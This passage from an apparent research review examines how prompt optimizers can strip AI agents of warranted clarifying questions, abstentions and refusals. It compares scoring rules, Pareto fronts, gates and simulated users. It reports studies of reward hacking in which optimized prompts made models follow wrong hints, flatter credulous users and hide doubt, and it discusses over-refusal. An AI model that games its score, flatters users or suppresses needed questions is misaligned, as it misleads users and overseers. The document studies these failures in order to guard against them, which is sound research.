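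The same guide prints prompts for two benchmarks that give opposite instructions about asking for confirmation. The prompt for Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a command line, tells the model not to ask the human to confirm assumptions. The prompt for τ-bench's retail section requires the model to list the details of any database change and get an explicit yes from the customer before making it. The contrast fits the idea that instructions are tailored to the test, since τ-bench's simulated customer can answer. But the confirmation step may just be one of the benchmark's company rules.

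Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, discouraged questions for a different reason. It tested GPT-5 before release and found that the model sometimes interrupted longer tasks to ask for clarification or next steps. In its new prompt, Cursor explained that users see the model's edits as proposals they can reject, so the model should "almost never ask the user whether to proceed with a plan". According to OpenAI's guide, which gives no figure, this improved performance on longer tasks. Many of the lost questions were presumably needless, since rejecting a bad edit takes little effort. Users still check the work, but after it is done instead of before. They have no equivalent way to reject a booking that an AI travel agent has already paid for with a stored card.

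Another of Cursor's edits may have accidentally removed the model's permission to ask clarifying questions. An older prompt told the model to be thorough and to use "additional tool calls or clarifying questions as needed". With GPT-5 this caused repetitive searching, so the team softened the wording. The printed part of the new version no longer mentions clarifying questions and tells the model to lean against asking for help if it can find the answer itself. OpenAI omits parts of both versions, so the permission may still be in the missing text.

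Later guides vary in how far they discourage questions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.1* includes an instruction to be "extremely biased for action" and to go ahead even if a request is somewhat ambiguous, but its restaurant booking example tells the model to ask for a missing name or time rather than guess. The *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* lists asking one to three precise clarifying questions as an option for ambiguous requests. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises developers of coding agents to specify when the agent should continue and when it should ask for help.

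OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would make assumptions, and provides prompts for developers who want fewer interruptions. One of them tells the model to do all the authorized work first, so that the user approves a finished result, such as a website ready to publish. In the SimpleQA experiments, an instruction not to abstain raised accuracy only for the model that had often abstained. By the same reasoning, a prompt optimizer scored on task completion could gain more from suppressing questions when the model asks more of them.

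OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a newer guide, has a narrower rule. The model should stop to clarify only if the scope of the task changes significantly, something concrete blocks it, the user has to make a decision, or the next step is irreversible or destructive. Developers can also give the model a tool that sends the user a question while the model continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. In the travel example, the agent could check the employee's calendar while it waits for an answer about Portland, so asking would delay the task less.

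These guides don't report how often a model asked questions before and after the new instructions, or how many of the questions it stopped asking were warranted.

### What a question is worth when someone can answer

Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured how much asking questions helps a coding agent when a simulated user can reply. The agent was Seed OSS 36B, an open-weight coding model, running in OpenHands. They had GPT-5 rewrite SWE-bench Verified issues to leave out details such as the error message or the steps to reproduce the bug. On 700 such issues, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% with the full text to 23.7%.

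In the main experiment, a separate model read the incomplete issue and wrote questions before the agent started work. The simulated user answered from the full issue, and the agent received the answers as extra context. The table shows the published success rates as counts out of 250 issues.

| Who asked the questions | Average number of questions | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 56 (22.4%) |
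| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 74 (29.6%) |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 89 (35.6%) |
| CLARITI, trained for the purpose | 3.0 | 92 (36.8%) |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full issue | 0 | 104 (41.6%) |

GPT-5's questions recovered about 69% of the success lost to missing information, and CLARITI's recovered about 75%. That difference is only three issues and could easily be due to chance. CLARITI did as well as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions, although it is a small model with 8 billion parameters.

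This experiment used the framework whose canned reply forbids the agent from asking for help. With that reply, asking about a missing error message would not have helped the agent. When someone could answer, asking questions led to 33 or 36 more solved issues out of 250.

But the size of the gain depends on the set-up. The researchers removed the information on purpose, so nearly every issue had something worth asking about, and the simulated user had the missing text. Real users may not know the answer or may take a day to reply. The separate model also decided whether to ask, so the experiment measures the value of good questions but not how readily a coding agent asks them under a particular prompt.

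CLARITI's training gives a more precise idea of a good question. The researchers first trained the model on examples and then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to raise a reward. The reward has four parts:

```
r = ¼ · (r_new + r_specific + r_answerable + r_relevant)
```

The first part, r_new, is the share of questions whose answers are not already in the incomplete issue. The second, r_specific, is the share that are neither generic nor near-duplicates of others. The third, r_answerable, is the share whose answers appear in the full issue, which stands in for what a user would know. The fourth, r_relevant, is the average weight of the questions' topics. Topics that mattered more to success in the 700-issue test have higher weights, with error messages and other signs of the failure weighted highest.

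A set of questions that fails one part gets no reward, and the later parts are skipped. The order matters because a redundant question would otherwise score well on answerability. For example, if an issue reports that the build fails with exit code 1, asking for the exit code is pointless, but the question counts as answerable because the full issue contains the answer.

The reward does not include whether the agent solved the issue. Vijayvargiya and colleagues thought that including it would take too much computation, since every set of questions would need a full agent run, and that success or failure wouldn't show which question had helped.

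The agent solved fewer issues when part of the reward was removed. It solved 32.0% without the part for relevant topics and 24.4% without the part for answerable questions, compared with 22.4% when it asked no questions. The researchers conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its context. Their numbers don't fully support this, because the agent still did slightly better than it did without questions. The share of answerable questions also fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too little to explain such a large drop in success.

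Asking more questions did not reliably help either. As the number of questions grew, success leveled off and a smaller share of the questions were answerable. On one issue, GPT-5 asked only questions that the full text could not answer, while CLARITI asked none. An instruction to ask whenever anything is unclear would therefore produce many needless questions, and a developer could reasonably want an optimizer to remove them.

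Anyone who runs these tests can already use a simulated user. In *SWE Interact*, the instructions for an interactive version of SWE-bench, GPT-4o plays the human. A simulated user requires an extra model call for each question and can make mistakes, but unlike with a canned reply, the score can depend on whether a question was useful.

### Measuring questions before and after optimization

Han and Kim counted abstentions and Shao and colleagues counted refusals, but neither study tracked clarifying questions or requests for human input. Optimizers for whole agents often have other goals. In *Evolving Excellence*, Brookes, Voskanyan and colleagues (2025) used an optimizer called ARTEMIS to tune the prompts and settings of four agents, with scores such as the acceptance rate of solutions, the speed of code, accuracy and cost. None of these scores rewards asking questions. For an agent that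 solves mathematics problems, ARTEMIS cut the number of tokens by 39.1% with a small loss in correctness. The problems were complete, so the agent had nothing to ask. If a developer applied the same cost goal to an agent that talks to users, every question would lower the agent's score.

The evidence lacks a comparison between a seed prompt that tells the agent when to ask questions and the prompts an optimizer makes from it. The comparison needs to use the same interactive test for both, because a test that ends at the agent's first question can't show whether that question was useful.

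*Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides most of what such a test needs, though it doesn't study prompt optimizers. Its benchmark, OR-Clarify, has 100 cases based on business planning problems, such as routing couriers or scheduling production. The cases leave out 178 facts in total, and an agent has to find out what is missing before it sets up the mathematical problem. For example, the description may not mention whether a courier must return to the starting point.

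The researchers define a complete request in a way that also suggests when a question is warranted. Let P be the request, B(P) the set of plausible ways to fill its gaps, and φ(P, c) the problem that results from filling them in way c. The request is complete if

```
| { φ(P, c) : c in B(P) } | = 1
```

In words, a request is complete if every plausible reading of it leads to the same problem. For the travel agent, φ would be the booking. "Get me to Portland" is incomplete if the employee could plausibly mean either city, because the two readings lead to different tickets. If her calendar shows a meeting in the Oregon office that day, only one reading is plausible and the agent doesn't need to ask. The definition treats an unstated seat preference the same as an unstated city, so Ge and colleagues also label each missing fact by its severity.

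OR-Clarify's simulated user answers only the current question. An agent gets credit for a missing fact only if it asks about that fact specifically, or explicitly checks an assumption about it, before declaring itself ready. A vague request for further details earns no credit. The benchmark also records whether the agent silently treated an unconfirmed detail as settled, stopped too early, or asked too much. Ge and colleagues found that strong agents often declared themselves ready while important facts were still missing.

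A test of prompt optimizers could use pairs of tasks, one complete and one with a decisive fact removed. The optimizer would run several times from the same seed prompt with a completion score, with some runs giving a canned reply to the agent's questions and others scoring only the first output. Each resulting prompt would then be tested on new tasks with the simulated user. Questions are warranted on the incomplete tasks and needless on the complete ones, so the question rate on each would show whether the optimizer removed warranted questions, needless ones or both. The test should also count silent assumptions, because an agent may ask about a trivial detail and still guess a decisive fact, such as the city.

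The test has to be fairly large. With 200 incomplete tasks, a fall in warranted questions from 75% to 60% would be about three times its standard error if the results for the two prompts were independent. With 50 tasks, the same fall would be only about 1.6 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. Several runs of the optimizer are necessary with either number of tasks.

Requests for human input need separate tasks, such as the fare above the policy limit. The test should check whether the agent asks the travel manager and whether it waits for the decision. An agent that sends the question and buys the ticket in the same step fails the second check, and a tool that lets it keep working before the manager answers makes this mistake easier. τ-bench could provide part of this measurement, since OpenAI's prompt for the benchmark's retail section tells the agent to transfer the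 customer to a human only if it cannot handle the request itself. Counting correct and needless transfers before and after optimization would require labels for the tasks that call for a transfer, but no new simulated user.

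## Scores and constraints that protect justified deferral

Labels that mark when an agent should ask, decline or hand over can also go into the optimizer's score, so that the optimizer stops selecting against warranted deferral. A deferral-aware objective is a score or constraint that credits warranted deferral or penalizes its loss. These objectives differ mainly in what the developer must know about each task beforehand.

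### The 100 tasks under other scoring rules

In the earlier example, prompt A asked a question on all 12 ambiguous tasks and declined all 8 forbidden ones. Prompt B never deferred and outscored A by 73 points to 60. The table shows other ways to score the same outputs, on the assumption that every unsolved clear task ends in a wrong answer. The marked tasks are the 20 where the owner wants a deferral.

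| Scoring rule | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Completion score | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Completion score, minus a point for each wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| The same, with forbidden bookings counted as wrong | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| No points on marked tasks, whatever the agent does | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Credit for deferring on the 8 forbidden tasks only | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Credit for deferring on all 20 marked tasks | 0.80 | 0.62 |

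Crediting all 20 marked tasks puts prompt A 18 points ahead. Labeling only some of them protects justified deferral much less. For example, a company's travel policy may list the forbidden purchases, but nobody has searched old requests for ambiguous ones. If only the 8 forbidden tasks are labeled, prompt B still gets credit for its five lucky guesses and the gap shrinks to one task, so a search could easily return either prompt.

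Withholding points for acting is not enough by itself, because prompt B still wins by two clear tasks, the same margin as on a development set without marked tasks.

### Penalties for wrong answers

A three-valued score gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a deferral and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than deferring only if the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). The developer doesn't have to label any tasks, but the metric has to detect deferrals.

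With λ = 1, prompt B loses 2 points on the ambiguous tasks, where 5 of its guesses are right and 7 are wrong. It still beats prompt A because it gains 4 points on the forbidden tasks, where 6 bookings pass the check and 2 fail, and leads by 4 points on the clear tasks. Prompt A scores higher only if λ exceeds about 1.86. If the check counted forbidden bookings as wrong, prompt A would score higher at any λ above 0.54.

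The clearest evidence that such a score changes behaviour comes from training a model's weights. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. A correct answer always earned 1 point and a wrong one always lost 1, but the reward for abstaining varied. The table shows results on test questions that came with retrieved documents. Its threshold column applies the earlier formula, and the shares of correct answers are calculated from the published scores.

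| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstention almost disappeared when it was scored the same as an error (−1), and it rose with each increase in that score. Raising the score for abstaining from −1 to 0 halved the wrong answers and lowered the share of correct answers by less than four percentage points. Raising it further to +0.5 was a worse trade-off, because correct answers fell by six points and errors by less than four.

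Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for an abstention. However, they judge the models by correct answers minus wrong ones, which also values an abstention at 0, so their test favours the model trained with that reward. An owner who values an abstention at half a point would prefer the model trained with +0.5, which then scores 51.6 out of 100, against 49.2 for the model trained with 0.

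Their training method compares several responses to the same question. If a wrong answer and an abstention both get −1, they tie, so training doesn't favour the abstention even when the model has no correct answer to offer. The same kind of tie occurs in GEPA when the model asks which Portland the user means under a careful prompt and books Maine under a hasty one, since both prompts score 0. Under a three-valued score, the Maine booking gets −1, so the careful prompt scores higher on that task. It would still score lower than a hasty prompt if the model happened to guess Oregon under the hasty one, so the protection works only on average, over several ambiguous tasks.

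### Weighted sums

Developers who have labels can score completion and deferral separately and add them up:

```
p* = argmax over p in C of  w · K(p) + (1 − w) · D(p)
```

Here K is the share of clear tasks solved, D is the warranted-deferral rate on the marked tasks, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight determines how many clear tasks make up for one lost deferral. With 80 clear tasks, 20 marked ones and equal weights, losing one warranted deferral lowers the score as much as failing four clear tasks. At w = 0.9, solving one more clear task raises the score by more than losing two warranted deferrals lowers it. Few owners will have thought about their preferences in these terms, and a weight that sounds cautious may protect deferral less than they expect.

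Sinha, Cui and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at this with GPT-3.5 in *Survival of the Safest*. They optimized prompts for accuracy on a simple task and for "security", for which a judge model checked the responses to harmful requests. Their search rewrites prompts using feedback on one objective until the gain falls below 0.01, does the same for the other, then combines prompts from the resulting pool. Between stages, it keeps the prompts that score best on one objective among those with similar scores on the other. The researchers contrast this alternation with methods that optimize all objectives in parallel and then choose among the best trade-offs.

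On an animal classification task with equal weights, the average candidate scored 0.84 under this alternation, 0.68 when the researchers optimized the objectives in parallel, and 0.52 when they switched objectives without finishing work on either. On sentiment analysis, the three strategies scored nearly the same.

The next table compares the method with four optimizers that used accuracy alone. Each cell gives accuracy, then security.

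| Optimizer | Sentiment | Orthography | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhaseEvo | 94%, 63% | 72%, 41% | 96%, 48% |
| APE | 93%, 96% | 69%, 30% | 79%, 100% |
| PromptBreeder | 93%, 100% | 71%, 63% | 100%, 96% |
| InstructZero | 93%, 98% | 51%, 36% | 82%, 91% |
| Survival of the Safest, equal weights | 93%, 100% | 61%, 93% | 99%, 99% |

Optimizing for accuracy alone did not always produce an unsafe prompt. PromptBreeder matched or nearly matched the two-objective method on two of the three tasks. The comparison omits security scores for the seed prompts, so a score like APE's 30% on orthography could mean that the search lowered security or that it was low to begin with.

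Orthography is the one task with a clear trade-off. Putting all the weight on one objective produced a prompt with 71% accuracy and 44% security, and putting it all on the other produced one with 61% accuracy and 93% security. The paper defines α as the weight on security but reports the less secure prompt under α = 1 and the more secure one under α = 0, so the labels are evidently reversed. Each task has 50 test items, so the ten-point gap in accuracy could be chance, but the 49-point gap in security, measured on 150 harmful requests, is too large to be chance.

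Another published candidate had 69% accuracy and 80% security. Giving accuracy three quarters of the weight would select this prompt, while equal weights select the one with 61% accuracy and 93% security. The search does not show which weighting is right.

High security scores in this study may also reflect little judgment about when to refuse. The instructions for writing security feedback treat both a canned refusal and a reply that the model cannot answer without more information as safe. No test used harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. One optimized prompt restricts the output to a sentiment label, so a model could answer a request for malware with "negative", which is harmless but not a refusal.

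### Pareto fronts

A Pareto front postpones the choice of weights. It consists of the prompts that no other prompt dominates, with dominance judged here on whole objectives instead of single tasks. Prompts A and B are both on the front, so somebody still has to choose between them, but that person can see that prompt B scores 2.5 points higher on the clear tasks and loses all the warranted deferrals.

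Zhao, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Prompt Optimization*, object that a weighted sum fixes a linear trade-off in advance and can miss useful parts of the Pareto front. Suppose a careful prompt has 60% completion and 100% warranted deferral, a hasty one has 80% and 0%, and a compromise has 68% and 50%. Each prompt beats each of the others on one of the two scores, but no weighting ranks the compromise first. Jafari, Mekala and colleagues, in *MORL-Prompt*, make the related point that a search can maximize the average of several rewards without balancing them.

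*Pareto Prompt Optimization* introduces ParetoPrompt, a method that trains a small model to write prompts by comparing them in pairs. If one prompt dominates the other, training favours the dominant prompt. Otherwise, training keeps the two about equally likely. On a task that turned negative restaurant reviews into positive ones, with style, content and fluency as objectives, its prompts covered about four times as much of the space of trade-offs as those found with a plain sum of the objectives. The experiments did not include refusals or questions. The researchers also warn that dominance becomes rare as the number of objectives grows, which leaves the training with little to learn from. This could affect a developer who tracks five objectives: completion, refusals, abstentions, questions and needless deferrals.

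GEPA builds its Pareto front by comparing prompts task by task on a single metric, so the front doesn't automatically protect deferral. If the metric gives a point for asking a clarifying question about Portland, a careful prompt can stay on the front because of that task alone. But GEPA picks the final prompt by its average score, so deferral also has to count for enough in that average.

### When objectives interfere

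Adding an objective can make the search for better prompts less effective. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) extended TextGrad to optimize prompts for a model that grades summaries on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency, and measured how well its grades correlated with human ones. With Qwen3 models, 6 of 10 configurations never improved on the initial instruction, "Rate from 1 to 5".

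The researchers found two causes. First, when one call had to give feedback on all four criteria together, the feedback became generic, and a judge model's rating of its specificity fell from 9.0 to 3.7 out of 10. Second, good instructions interfered with each other. When the researchers put the best separately optimized instruction for each criterion into one prompt, the average correlation was 0.220, compared with 0.305 for separate prompts and 0.284 for the initial prompt. They suspect that long instructions drew attention away from short ones, as the fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens while the relevance instruction still had about 4.

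A one-sentence deferral rule beside a page of booking strategies has the same imbalance. But this isn't always a problem, since Claude Haiku 4.5 kept following its short abstention rule in Han and Kim's much longer optimized prompts. The problem may also be smaller with better models. When Darshan and Divekar switched to DeepSeek v4, every configuration improved. Separate optimization still brought the largest gain, from 0.287 to 0.403, but the prompts that covered all four criteria started higher and ended between 0.409 and 0.429.

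The study suggests giving the proposer separate feedback on completion and deferral, although nobody has tested this for deferral. A check that rejected worse prompts also helped somewhat. Without it, correlation in one configuration fell from 0.283 to 0.184 within seven steps. Scores stayed level when the check was used, because it could block bad revisions but not produce good ones.

### Gates and filters

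A gate replaces the exchange rate with a rule. Inside the search, it can cancel the points for any output that breaks a stated requirement:

```
μ'(y) = μ(y)  if output y meets every requirement that applies,  otherwise 0
```

A filter at the end of the search applies a rule to whole prompts:

```
p* = argmax K(p)   subject to   D(p) ≥ D(seed) − ε   and   N(p) ≤ N(seed) + ε
```

N is the needless-deferral rate and ε is the loss the owner tolerates. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) studies this kind of problem, where the goal is to find the best prompt that satisfies a constraint, and also studies how to find a Pareto front. Both rules need marked tasks and a reliable check. A gate on outputs also needs to credit correct deferrals. Without that credit, prompt B wins by 62 to 60, as in the table of scoring rules.

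Han and Kim tried a simple version of each. Their filter re-evaluated the top three candidates from every run on the validation questions and, for question answering, on 50 unanswerable ones. It rejected any candidate that broke an unscored requirement more often than the seed prompt did, and it returned the seed if none passed. Their gate inside the search gave a score of zero to any output that broke an applicable requirement and reported the violation as feedback. Under the preregistered standard, a method succeeded if it cut new violations by at least half and lost no more than one point of exact match. Neither method met that standard in any question-answering configuration.

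On HotpotQA, the filter rejected all 21 optimized candidates and returned the seed prompt in all nine runs, so the entire accuracy gain was lost. The table shows what the gate inside the search did on HotpotQA, with responses capped at 200 tokens.

| Measure | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match without the gate | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Exact match with the gate | 47.4% | 18.6% | 37.7% |
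| Output was only valid JSON, without the gate | 19.2% | 32.7% | 63.6% |
| Output was only valid JSON, with the gate | 73.7% | 9.5% | 78.4% |

The gate lowered exact match by 6 points for GEPA and 14 points for TextGrad. MIPROv2 returned the seed prompt in all six of its gated runs on the two question-answering tasks. New violations under GEPA and TextGrad fell by 28% to 69%, depending on the requirement.

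The 200-token cap distorted the filter's result because every response it cut off counted as breaking the content rules. The filter therefore rejected prompts largely for a fault that disappeared with the 1,024-token cap. Han and Kim did not rerun the filter with the higher cap.

The filter might have rejected some of these prompts anyway, since it tolerated no loss. In three HotpotQA runs, even the seed prompt failed when re-evaluated as a candidate, because one or two responses had changed. On SQuAD 2.0, the cap cut nothing off and the optimized prompts abstained better than the seed, but the filter still returned the seed in four of nine runs.

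Rejecting every new prompt that scores lower on abstention would reject many that are no worse. By a rough calculation, if the old and new prompts each abstain correctly on 89% of unanswerable questions and their errors are independent, the new one will score lower on a given set of 50 more than 40% of the time. Allowing a drop of up to 10 points would reduce these false rejections to about 4%, but would also accept about half of the prompts that had truly lost 10 points. A larger set of test questions eases both problems.

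The gate inside the search had a different problem. The seed prompt asked for only a JSON object, but the model usually wrapped the object in code-formatting marks, which a program can easily strip. As a result, more than 90% of HotpotQA outputs and nearly all SQuAD 2.0 outputs failed the strict format check. The seed's gated validation score was about 5% on HotpotQA and zero on SQuAD 2.0, so the search could raise the score a great deal just by removing the marks. Han and Kim did not find out why MIPROv2 never adopted another prompt.

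Raising the cap did not recover the accuracy lost to this gate. At 1,024 tokens, GEPA scored 54.9% with the gate and 62.2% without it, while TextGrad scored 42.8% with it and 54.9% without it. The gated prompts produced less reasoning before the answer, so the format rule may have lowered accuracy by discouraging useful reasoning. The search included no unanswerable questions, so the gate also seems never to have checked abstention. The losses of 6 and 14 points therefore come mostly from enforcing a format and are weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost by protecting deferral. A fairer test would start from a seed that passes its own gate, allow enough tokens, and enforce only the deferral rules on tasks that call for them.

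### A simulated user

A simulated user that answers clarifying questions can replace labels marking the tasks where a prompt should ask one. With the earlier figures of 95% success after a reply and a penalty k of 0.05 points per question, prompt A gains 10.8 points on the 12 ambiguous tasks.

Prompt B still leads, 0.73 to 0.71, because the score credits its six forbidden bookings. If the score instead gives nothing for those bookings and credits refusals on the 8 forbidden tasks, prompt A leads 0.79 to 0.67. That lead is much larger than the one-task lead that the same eight labels gave without a simulated user. The labels complement the simulated user because its replies can show that a question was useful but not that a refusal was right.

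The developer has to write down what the user knows for each task, such as the city where the employee has her meeting. If the simulated user knows too much or answers too freely, the search will favour prompts that lead the agent to hand its work to the user. For example, the agent could ask, "Which flight should I book?" and copy the reply. If k is zero, questions on clear tasks carry no penalty, so the score gives the search no pressure to remove them. Setting k too high removes useful questions as well. The right value depends on how much interruptions bother real users, which the simulation cannot measure.

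### How a search can game deferral credit

An optimizer maximizes credit for deferral as literally as credit for completion, and the simplest way to earn deferral credit is to defer on every task. When 20 of 100 tasks are marked as justifying deferral, and only deferrals on those tasks earn a point, always deferring scores 20. But if the metric gives half a point for every deferral, always deferring scores 50, which might be more than a weak task model would earn by attempting the tasks.

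Optimizers already exaggerate other requirements that they are scored on. Distyl's *PrefPO*, a post about another prompt optimizer, describes a task that called for at least 50 sentences. TextGrad's prompt required 65, which made the output more likely to pass but longer than the task required. Other prompts banned far more words than the task did. With deferral, the same exaggeration would produce a prompt that makes the model ask about every destination, because the score rewards questions about ambiguous ones. A search will avoid this only if the development set also contains unambiguous requests with familiar place names.

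An optimizer could also fit the prompt to the way the developer made the test. Han and Kim deleted the evidence for their HotpotQA test, which shortened the context. Their development set did not include such questions, but if one did, a proposer that reads records of the runs might write a rule to abstain whenever the context is short. That rule would score well on new questions made the same way but fail on a long document that lacks the answer.

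The check for deferral is another weak point. If it looks for phrases such as "I'm not certain", a prompt can pass it by making the model add one to every answer. A model judge that reads the whole response is harder to game, but the developer still has to decide whether a hedged guess counts as an answer, an abstention or neither. Counting it as both would reward hedged guesses, which help the owner least.

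### Building a labelled test set

The label should record what the task's owner wants, and the owner is often not the person who runs the optimizer. The travel manager can label forbidden purchases by applying the company's policy. Ambiguous requests take more judgment to label. If two people who know the business disagree about a case, the developer can accept either behaviour or leave the case out, so that the prompt is not optimized to match one person's guess.

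Automatic labels are cheaper, but they measure only whether the model currently answers a question correctly. For one comparison method, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was correct, made "I don't know" the target answer. A model trained this way on factual questions abstained on 91.3% of the mathematics problems in GSM8K, although it had solved 83% before this training. With their three-valued reward, which needed no such labels, the model abstained on 2.7% of those problems. Adding the labels to that reward slightly worsened the average result on factual questions, which they attribute to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed. Such labels can go out of date in prompt optimization too, because a better prompt can let the model answer questions it failed with the seed prompt.

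The development set, like the final test, needs harmless lookalikes beside the harmful requests. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) found that training a model's weights on harmful requests pushes it more towards refusing harmless lookalikes than towards helping with them. A sentence in a prompt that tells the model to refuse may also make it refuse harmless lookalikes. *OPIUM* (2026), which adjusts a model's internal activations to reduce over-refusal, used 318 harmless requests that tend to trigger refusals and 320 harmful ones. Its evaluation separated direct refusal, safe partial help and full compliance, so a partly helpful answer did not have to be counted as a refusal or as full compliance.

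The same pairing works for questions with false premises. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) gave GEPA 50 validation questions with false presuppositions and 50 with true ones, and scored the answers from 0 to 5. According to its title, checking presuppositions poorly makes general question answering worse. If the set had included only questions with false presuppositions, a prompt that told the model to dispute every question could have scored very well.

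The proportion of marked tasks also acts as a hidden weight in the score. Suppose a development set has 20 tasks that warrant deferral and 80 clear ones. Prompt C makes all 20 warranted deferrals but solves only 55 of the clear tasks because it asks too often, while prompt D makes 12 and solves 62. With full credit for each warranted deferral, C wins by 75 points to 74. If only 2% of real requests warrant deferral, the same rates give C about 69% in use and D about 77%. The owner may still prefer C if a missed deferral can lose a non-refundable fare. An explicit weight or limit is a better way to set that preference than the number of test cases someone happened to collect.

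The developer also needs a separate labelled set for the final test, because after the search has tried many prompts on the marked tasks, the winning prompt's deferral rate on them will be partly luck. The model's provider may also block harmful requests. In *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (2025), a study that used DSPy to build a jailbreak detector, Azure's content filter blocked most of the requests and ended the optimization. A developer whose marked tasks include malware or fraud may need the provider's permission, or a model without such a filter, before the search can count the model's refusals.

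## Whether the change can be read in the optimized prompt

A prompt optimizer changes ordinary text, whereas training changes weights that nobody can read directly. If optimization has stopped an agent from asking questions, a reviewer may be able to find the responsible line and delete it. One set of experiments suggests that this often works, because the prompts that led a model to exploit its score usually included a plain description of the trick. But Han and Kim's results show that a rule can stay in the prompt while the model breaks it more often.

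### Prompts that describe the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, studied reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what the designer wanted. They built three tasks with deliberate flaws and ran GEPA on each. For comparison, they trained models on the same tasks with reinforcement learning.

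In Hinted MMLU, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint to a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint. In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas, and the reward favoured agreeing with users whose records showed they followed AI advice uncritically.

The third task, Word Chain, is the closest published parallel to suppressed deferral. The model builds a chain of words in which each neighbouring pair belongs to a familiar phrase, such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE (from "rock and roll" and "roll the dice"). It must also criticize its own links. A language model grades the chain after reading both the chain and the criticism, so admitting that a link is weak can make the grader reject a link it would otherwise have accepted. The scoring therefore rewards a model for confidently saying that all its links are sound.

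The parallel is inexact because Word Chain tests whether optimization suppresses expressions of doubt, not whether it stops a model from handing tasks back. A travel agent that asks which Portland the employee means scores zero because it hasn't booked anything, while a model that admits a weak link has finished its chain and loses points for the admission. If optimization suppresses either response, the user loses a warning that something needs checking. The user's request in Word Chain also told the model to list as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid, so an optimized system prompt had to work against an explicit instruction.

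The researchers report that in all three settings, the GEPA prompts that led to frequent hacking described the hacking in a significant majority of cases, but their post announcing the paper gives no percentages. Models that learned to hack at similar rates through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. A reviewer would easily notice the hack in one GEPA prompt for Targeted Sycophancy, which tells the model to sort users into skeptics and believers by their past behaviour and treat the believers' suspicions as "objectively true".

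This result covers only prompts that caused frequent hacking. A prompt that made an agent skip a quarter of the clarifying questions it should ask might not contain anything as explicit.

An optimized prompt can also reveal faults in the metric. In Targeted Sycophancy, the prompts often told the model to direct skeptical users to mental health professionals, which matched a reward criterion for suggesting that the user talk to a human. Biddulph and Carroll propose reading optimized prompts to find such incentives and then fixing the scoring. In Word Chain, the fix would be to remove the model's commentary before the grader reads the chain. If an optimizer adds "never ask for clarification", the metric probably counts questions as failures. Deleting the line fixes the current prompt, but the next search may well add it again unless the developer also changes the metric.

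### Deleting the offending lines

The same researchers had a language model delete only the instructions that described hacking from each prompt. The model given the edited prompts generally hacked less often and earned less of the flawed reward, but did better on what the designers wanted. The original prompts had evidently contained useful advice alongside the exploit. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to remove an optimized prompt's ban on questions without losing its gains in task completion.

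In a few cases, the edit removed the main description of the exploit but left wording that still encouraged it. In the multiple-choice setting, one leftover line described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it copy the script's answer more often when the hint was a fake grading script. In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Hacking still occurred, but less often than before the edit.

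A model can also learn a behaviour from worked examples that don't describe it, so anyone reviewing a MIPROv2 prompt has to read its examples as well as its instructions.

An optimized prompt may also fail to reveal habits that the model had before optimization. In an early version of Word Chain, the user's request asked the model to explain "with a ruthlessly critical eye" how strong each phrase was. The model often wrote no criticism, even without an optimized prompt. The optimizer could therefore leave this exploit unmentioned, and the researchers had to strengthen the request before they could study it. Similarly, if a travel agent already guesses at ambiguous destinations, its optimized prompt may contain nothing against asking questions, and the agent still won't ask any. Testing the seed prompt would show that the habit existed before optimization.

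Biddulph and Carroll also developed an automatic method for shortening prompts, which removes text that doesn't contribute to the reward. The shorter version makes an exploit easier to spot. But a completion score doesn't reward a rule about when to ask clarifying questions, so the method would probably remove that rule too. A developer who scores only completion can use the shortened prompt to help interpret the original, but shouldn't deploy it without checking what the method removed.

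### Rules that stay in the prompt

Han and Kim checked whether the key phrase of each original requirement was still in the prompt after optimization. The 63 cases came from four requirements in each of nine HotpotQA runs and three in each of nine SQuAD 2.0 runs. The phrase remained in 61 cases, but in 27 of those the model broke the requirement more often than under the seed prompt. Han and Kim had expected violations to increase mainly where the phrase had disappeared.

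Their check looks for an exact string, so it can't detect a rule that the optimizer has weakened or contradicted. Suppose the key phrase is "UNANSWERABLE", the word that marks an abstention. These two invented lines would both pass:

```
Return "UNANSWERABLE" only as a last resort.
Never return "UNANSWERABLE"; infer the most likely answer.
```

The first line weakens the rule and the second reverses it. A prompt could also keep the original sentence and add elsewhere that every question has an answer.

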